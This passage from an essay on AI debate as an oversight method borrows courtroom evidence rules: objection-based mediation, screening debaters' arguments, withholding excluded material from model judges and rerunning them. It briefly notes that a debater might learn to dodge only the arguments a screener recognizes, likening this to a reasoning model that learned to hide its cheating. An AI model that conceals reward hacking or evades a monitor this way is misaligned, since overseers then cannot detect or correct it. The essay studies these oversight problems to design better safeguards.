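The mediator's job is easier if it rules only when a debater objects, as trial judges usually do. The opponent then has to find and explain the problem, and the mediator has only one passage to consider. Debaters would need some reason not to object to everything, such as losing part of their allowance when an objection fails. Rules that need no judgement are even easier to enforce. Examples include a limit on length, a ban on mentioning the model's record in other debates, and a requirement to show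 the sentences around a quotation.

Training debaters to avoid certain arguments moves the problem to an earlier stage, because somebody still has to recognize those arguments to penalize them. A debater might learn to avoid only the versions the screener recognizes, much as OpenAI's reasoning model learned to hide its cheating.

Excluded material is easier to keep from the judge of an AI debate than from a jury. A witness speaks aloud, so jurors may hear an answer before anyone can object. A debate usually takes place in writing, and software can hold back each statement until the mediator approves it, whether the judge is a human or a model. The mediator decides what to admit, and the judge decides the debate. In a trial without a jury, one person does both jobs and has to read a document before excluding it. The legal scholar Mirjan Damaška has suggested that exclusion rules often have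 little effect in such trials, because professional judges also find it hard to forget what they know.

If inadmissible evidence does get through, a court has to choose between telling the jury to disregard it and ordering a new trial, which is so expensive that judges rarely do it. In AI debate, the developers can delete the passage and give the transcript to a fresh copy of the model judge. They would also have to delete any replies that mention the passage, or rerun the debate from that point. This should be more reliable than an instruction to disregard it, since Khan and colleagues' model judges sometimes accepted quotations that they had been instructed not to trust.

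Running the judge with and without a passage would also show how much the passage affects the verdict, but not whether the passage is misleading, because decisive honest evidence would change the verdict too.

Deleting evidence can't replace an instruction to use it for only one purpose, such as using the truck driver's earlier statement about five crates only to decide whether to believe him. Two copies of a judge could divide this work. The first would read the statement and rate the driver's credibility, and the second would decide the case after seeing that rating but not the statement.

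Neither method works if the judge already knows the material. A model judge may have been trained on a published story or news report, and deleting a passage from the transcript won't remove what the model learned in training.
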